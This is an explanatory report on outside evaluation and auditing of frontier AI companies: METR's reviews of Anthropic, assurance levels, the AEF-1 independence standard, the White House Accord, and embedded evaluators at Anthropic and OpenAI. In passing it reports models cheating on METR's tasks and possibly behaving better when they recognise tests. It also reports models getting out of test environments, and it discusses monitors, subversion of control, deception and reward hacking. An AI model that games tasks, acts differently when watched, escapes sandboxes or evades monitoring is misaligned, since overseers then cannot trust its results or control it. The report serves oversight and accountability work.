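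One objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behaved better because of it. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, which suggested that there might be more. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. It warned that it had not tested the two models under the same conditions or looked for cheating in quite the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

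METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR thought such a small survey could easily miss a dangerous new ability and recommended proper tests instead.

METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms after Anthropic responded to them in private correspondence. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

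METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it was not available before the release, so a review done then, when it could have affected the decision, would have been less reassuring.

Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the five redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR thought that all five were justified overall, with some reservations. One of the four passages redacted for intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would have given operational security as a further reason for the fifth redaction, and it thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

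Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required. In October, Anthropic asked for no changes. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but it allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have noticed that the review never appeared, though they would not have known why. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

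### May 2026: a conclusion without adequate support

METR's most critical review covered only the section of Anthropic's February 2026 general risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. From this it inferred that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

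METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research since its release. Anthropic could have accurately announced that METR agreed with its conclusion while omitting the most useful finding, that the report did not adequately support it.

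Most of the evidence came from the same staff survey, and this time METR obtained the questions. The most serious criticism in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the answer options. Employees had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

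Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, contacting only the people who gave worrying answers risks biasing the result, because it corrects errors in only one direction.

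The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out. METR treated this and the small sample as minor problems. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 employees at random and none had thought the threshold was met, as many as 17% of its comparable staff might have thought so, at 95% confidence. METR's earlier experiments had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

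METR also had a more basic objection to the argument. It said AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the general direction. Ruling out full automation would therefore not rule out the danger from such a speedup.

For this review, Anthropic gave METR a confidential document with its internal review of the report, details of the survey and follow-up conversations, and some results from its monitoring of whether AI was speeding up its research. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final text on 27 April. The text again contained one review of the original report and another that allowed for expected corrections. Anthropic again had a veto but removed nothing from either review. The section had no marked redactions for METR to assess, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published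 more of the evidence behind the section.

METR's review did not cover the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its conclusions did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment made with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In its earlier reviews METR had checked Anthropic's arguments, but for this report it made its own assessment of whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them.

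The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning text, and examine confidential evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts about the project, describes six main findings on what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. A developer's own report may leave out such questions or define them too narrowly.

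METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential evidence could go into the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. These terms are better than the veto that Anthropic had held, because a company could not suppress an unwelcome conclusion, though it could still make one harder to believe by refusing to let METR publish the supporting evidence.

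A company could also leave the project without being named, which probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for something new. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, perhaps because it disliked its private report. METR also admitted that its wish to keep good relations with the companies had affected its choices, though it did not say how much. Few evaluators say this openly, but any evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next assessment must feel some of the same pressure.

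OpenAI describes its own review of outside assessments as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. As worded, this is wider than the right to withhold confidential evidence. Accuracy checks are often useful. METR, for example, withdrew several criticisms of Anthropic after hearing the company's explanations. But evaluators and companies can disagree about what is accurate, and Anthropic and METR might each have considered their own summary of the staff survey accurate. If the company makes the final decision, it could treat a disagreement about the strength of its evidence as a factual error. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual mistakes but no influence over the conclusions.

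### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in such reviews. They borrowed the idea from other industries, where an auditor may offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. A review's level depends on the auditor's access, the time available and how much the auditor has to trust the company.

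| | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with reasoning text and filters on or off; some internal documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
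| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Some internal information from the model; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
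| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access to systems, computing hardware and decision-making, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In practice, AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in how the auditor treats the company's statements. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in service. They can then report that the company's results were genuine and that it followed its own procedure for the release. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, though perhaps not determined fraud.

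The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues worry that an audit can be right about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a company's public chatbot well protected while an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions poses most of the risk. Even an accurate finding can go out of date quickly if the company adds a new tool to the chatbot or relaxes a filter.

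AAL-4 is meant for situations where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might eventually verify an agreement between the United States and China, and they borrow from arms control as well as accounting. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when the paper came out. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure about both dates.

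Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors could already do it, and because it gives the public more than a company's own assessment would. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likewise compared the level to the outside testing that AI companies already had. The recommendation would therefore mainly affect companies that don't already work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit.

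Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible definition of this group is companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. A mistake about such a company could do more harm, which justifies a more expensive audit. Brundage and colleagues expected the necessary methods to be ready by mid-2026. The expense seems manageable. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited, not counting its staff's time. Brundage and colleagues describe all their cost estimates as very uncertain.

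### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, had published a different kind of standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence, their access and the publication of their work, and includes a checklist for them to complete. It sets a minimum that evaluators either meet or do not, whereas the assurance levels grade how deep an audit goes.

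AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the company or its competitors. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these conditions are far too weak. The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator could have left the company a month earlier, or have a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

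He gives two examples from METR's work. One contributor to the *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but METR correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

AEF-1 also has no explicit rule against control by a competitor. On Bak-Coleman's reading, OpenAI could control a firm that evaluates Anthropic, and the firm would only have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. He points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire later became one of OpenAI's assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines, under which a member with ties to a competing manufacturer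 may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, does not require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the Forum's twelve members, which wrote the rules and must also follow them, share many funders and people. One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

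Bak-Coleman shows that the checklist can miss important conflicts, and adding a question about the past few years would be an easy improvement. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for members of the Forum, propose a stronger measure, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. But AEF-1 does have a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would mention a recent job even though it isn't on the checklist. Bak-Coleman also doesn't show that any of these ties changed a result. METR's May 2026 review is some evidence that evaluators don't simply tell companies what they want to hear, because METR criticised Anthropic despite depending on its cooperation.

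### METR's reviews against the two standards

Brundage and colleagues labeled METR's October 2025 review AAL-1, which seems about right, though the review does not fit that level exactly. METR saw an unredacted safety argument and interviewed an employee, which is closer to AAL-2. But it did less testing than the description of AAL-1 suggests, and relied mostly on documents and on measurements it had already made for other purposes.

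In the reviews of March and May 2026, METR also asked detailed questions and got useful answers, but Anthropic's own staff produced most of the evidence. In its accounts of the three reviews, METR does not report repeating Anthropic's tests or checking that the model in the documents was the one in service, both of which an AAL-2 auditor would do. Each review also concerned a single argument about a few models, so it gives little assurance about Anthropic as a whole. The *Frontier Risk Report* is broader, covering agents and internal models at four companies.

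METR does well on the independence conditions of AEF-1. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which does not sell AI models, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR still needs developers' permission to see their evidence.

That dependence was clearest in the terms of publication. Anthropic's veto over the reviews of March and May let it decide whether the public could read them. The veto did not give Anthropic control of METR as an organisation, which is what AEF-1's condition on control concerns. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish strong criticism both times, but a company with more to hide could have accepted the same terms and used the veto.

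The three reviews of Anthropic also lacked an external standard. METR judged whether the company's evidence and reasoning supported its conclusions, and did not test whether Anthropic had complied with a law or its own safety framework. METR was therefore reviewing an argument more than auditing a company, and its term for this work, "external review", is accurate. All three reviews appeared after the models they covered had been released, so none could have informed the original release decisions.

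## Evaluators working inside the companies, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. By December, Anthropic had given six METR staff that kind of access, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations. In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR had relied mostly on documents and answers that the company supplied. Embedded evaluators can check things themselves, but only within the limits of their contracts. One of OpenAI's four assessors complained publicly about its access within three weeks.

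### What led to the September promises

METR had already tried the idea on a small scale. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues at the research institute GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

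In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The Hugging Face incident changed what people expected outside testing to cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine through an API. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest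 in this argument, but the incident supports it. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise in an essay on pacing the development of frontier AI. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, presumably because competitors won't hold back based on a promise they can't check. He said Anthropic was committing to this regardless of what the other companies did.

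OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues say only Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. They say Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, which commits neither company to anything specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke in favour of embedding evaluators.

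### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's support for embedded evaluators.

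The two-page agreement has four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should also assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts on those reports.

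The Accord goes further than the Hiroshima Code and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, neither of which called for an auditor. It also calls for the outsider to examine the company's controls, which is closer to an audit than testing a model is. But each company designs its own controls, and none of the four layers that Mascellino describes includes publishing the auditor's findings.

The agreement is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms similarly. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

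Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her examples are good. A firm that helped design a company's controls may be reluctant to find fault with them, and customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as an endorsement of the whole system. She also thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and professional auditors, since neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

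The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

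Under these deadlines, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards in place, so an auditor who starts at New Year may have no agreed standards to audit against. The auditor could spend January helping the company write them, but would then be judging its own work, which is the conflict that Desai describes.

### Conditions for credible work inside a company

The most specific proposals for embedded evaluation came from outside government. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter with over 100 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as well as people from METR, Transluce and other organisations that might do the work. All signed in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*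 (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a time limit.
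4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will continue if they reach such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

Like the Illinois audit law, the conditions allow a company to pay its evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The ban on other significant business is stricter and could exclude many of the large consultancies.

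GovAI published its paper three days later. Charnock and colleagues organise the subject around seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they can turn to if the company ignores a problem. They recommend that evaluators examine at least three areas. The first is whether the company's monitoring covers what its AI agents do and whether anyone follows up the alarms. The second is whether agents can get round their restrictions. The third is whether models stay aligned throughout development and whether the company's methods are likely to work on more capable models.

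The paper and the letter largely agree on access. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator should get any further information it requests unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. This puts the burden of justification on the company, which seems right because an outsider often can't explain why a document matters before reading it.

They also want assessments to be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Companies change their models and monitoring so often that a report based on a visit of a few weeks may be out of date by the time it appears. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company hasn't yet acted on. A named senior employee should be responsible for the response, and the company should publish its plans and progress. Serious unresolved problems should go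 to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to government.

Developers have some reasons to hesitate about hosting evaluators on site. Evaluators are likely to come across trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, and may uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Supporting them also takes up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and contractual cooling-off periods. Nuclear plants and banks already accept inspectors on site, but those inspectors have legal powers, which matter most when a company wants them to leave.

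### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). This comes close to the Forum's condition on access, which also compares evaluators' access with that of a company's own risk assessment staff.

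The terms on publication also improved. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of March and May but never did. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new arrangement METR publishes its risk assessments and Anthropic cannot stop it. METR had asked for this change in the spring.

Anthropic can still require redactions, and its right to do so looks less narrow in practice than the company presents it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, though METR could disclose that the company had done so. The Forum would have limited Anthropic to redactions that protect a short list of critical interests, but that list includes intellectual property, which a company could interpret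 broadly.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. This fits the Forum's condition that companies use several organisations with different expertise. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so only METR's terms are a fair test of Amodei's promise. A statement about Anthropic's "independent evaluators" may not apply to all of them.

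### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with a different task for each of four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the wording. Depending on what each evaluation needs, OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training its models or using them internally.

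Apollo Research is asking the broadest question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

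METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for good results. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run and set its own priorities within it. METR had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it does seem closer to technical help than to an outside check.

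Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms unusually clearly. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full reasoning text. It can also see selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. GovAI's proposal was stricter on companies, which would have needed a specific reason to refuse a request.

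OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which has some authority over the company, will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions.

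The public will see less. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say whether the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the case for embedded evaluators rests largely on the danger from such models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

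Apollo has different limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, and it treats these delays as periods for responsible disclosure.

The most unusual rules cover quoting staff. If, for example, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test after a worrying result, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the training records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule stops unverified claims from appearing as fact in a public report, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence its records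 are least likely to contain, such as why somebody overruled a warning.

The table compares the two companies' terms with what the Forum and GovAI recommended.

| | Forum and GovAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works inside | Several organisations with different expertise | Six METR staff; narrower terms for other evaluators | Apollo (six staff), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| How long | Continuously | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
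| Access | The same as senior staff who do similar work | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and systems for each task |
| Who decides on publication | The evaluator | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, but OpenAI can request delays, and Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Only for a short list of critical interests | Any non-public information, in the case of METR's November report | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |

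### The distance between Altman's promise and the pilot

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Many other safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

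She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where a real employee would see what colleagues were worried about. Apollo can talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An employee with a serious concern might well keep quiet under that rule, especially a few weeks after OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff in a dispute over confidential information.

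OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list and could get formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

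The reply is partly fair, because nobody has the authority to set a standard and pilots usually start small. But the Forum and GovAI had published detailed proposals two months earlier, and Altman had promised employee-like access, not a pilot leading towards it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, and thinks the company chose good partners. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Four outside assessors may well be enough to satisfy the Accord, which requires little. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

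### Apollo's complaint about its scope

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment "to be one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. So Apollo had accepted the work knowing that the terms were limited, and was now complaining that OpenAI was offering even less.

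OpenAI disputes this. Mark Chen, its head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, writing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

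Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, and it may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. But the announced first stage already included selected public and unreleased models, evaluation results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke it.

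The difference greatly affects what Apollo can conclude. With records from one part of one model's training, Apollo might be able to say whether that part rewarded subversion. It could not say whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and it could say little about whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. A report on such a narrow question could be accurate and still mislead readers who remembered only that Apollo had spent four months inside OpenAI.

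Apollo could speak publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the agreement had been fully confidential, outsiders would probably have learned of the problem only from the final report, if at all. But Chen's reaction suggests that using this right has negative consequences for the evaluator, and a smaller one hoping for another invitation might have stayed silent. The two sides were still talking on 5 December. OpenAI has reason to settle the matter, because it has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can keep AI safe by hosting outside organisations such as Apollo.

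### Payment and independence

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary desks. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments either, and it needs developers' money less than most evaluators do. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A developer unhappy with METR could end its access but could not bankrupt it, which meets the purpose of the Forum's condition on funding.

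Gyges doubts METR's independence in other respects. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

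He was writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Giving up the veto answers some of his criticism, since Anthropic can no longer block a hostile report outright. His point about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The social ties are harder to judge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or lived near one another. Disclosing these ties and using a mix of evaluators would be a more realistic way to reduce the problem than searching for experts who know nobody in the industry.

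The commercial evaluators raise plainer questions about independence. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Accenture is a harder case for Anthropic. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The Forum would also exclude firms that do other significant business with that company, and Accenture makes much of its money by helping large companies adopt new technology, including AI. If Accenture earns substantial fees from helping clients adopt Claude, a damaging report on Claude would hurt its sales. Anthropic could address this by publishing how much business the two companies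 do together and who pays for the evaluation.

### Whether access produces evidence

Some critics thought the argument over access missed a further problem. An evaluator can have access to a company's offices and many of its documents and still finish without evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader. Brookings makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

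If an embedded evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of an AI agent's work and finds no deception, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one transcript in 1,000 contains deception of a kind it would recognise. If the company runs a million such tasks a week, there could still be nearly 1,000 cases every week. If the company chose the 3,000 transcripts, the evaluator cannot draw even that conclusion. An evaluator therefore needs to control the sampling as well as see the records, and to publish its sampling method.

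Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. This is close to an ordinary audit. Results are easier to interpret because readers know what the company claimed and whether the evidence supported it. Missing access is also easier to notice, as the dispute over Apollo's four claims shows. But an evaluator who checks only the developer's claims may miss a danger the developer never mentioned, so evaluators also need some freedom to investigate beyond those claims.

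Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test is difficult when the model is unreleased and the company may redact the evidence. Other evaluators with similar access could repeat it, which is a practical reason for the Forum's condition that companies take in several organisations and let them disagree in public. OpenAI has taken in four, but they have separate tasks, so they will seldom check one another's results.

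### Researchers outside the chosen organisations

Academics gain little directly from these arrangements. No university is among OpenAI's four assessors or the evaluators that Anthropic has named. Neither promise gives ordinary account holders more access or legal protection, so a researcher who wants to test whether a chatbot writes racist abuse in Zulu is no better off. OpenAI's first assessments do not cover that subject either, because they concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

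The Forum's signatories, many of them professors, anticipated this. They wrote that embedded evaluation should complement other forms of oversight, not replace them, and asked companies to give independent researchers broader access. Transluce also says it will support efforts to expand access for others. No company has yet responded with a programme to broaden access.

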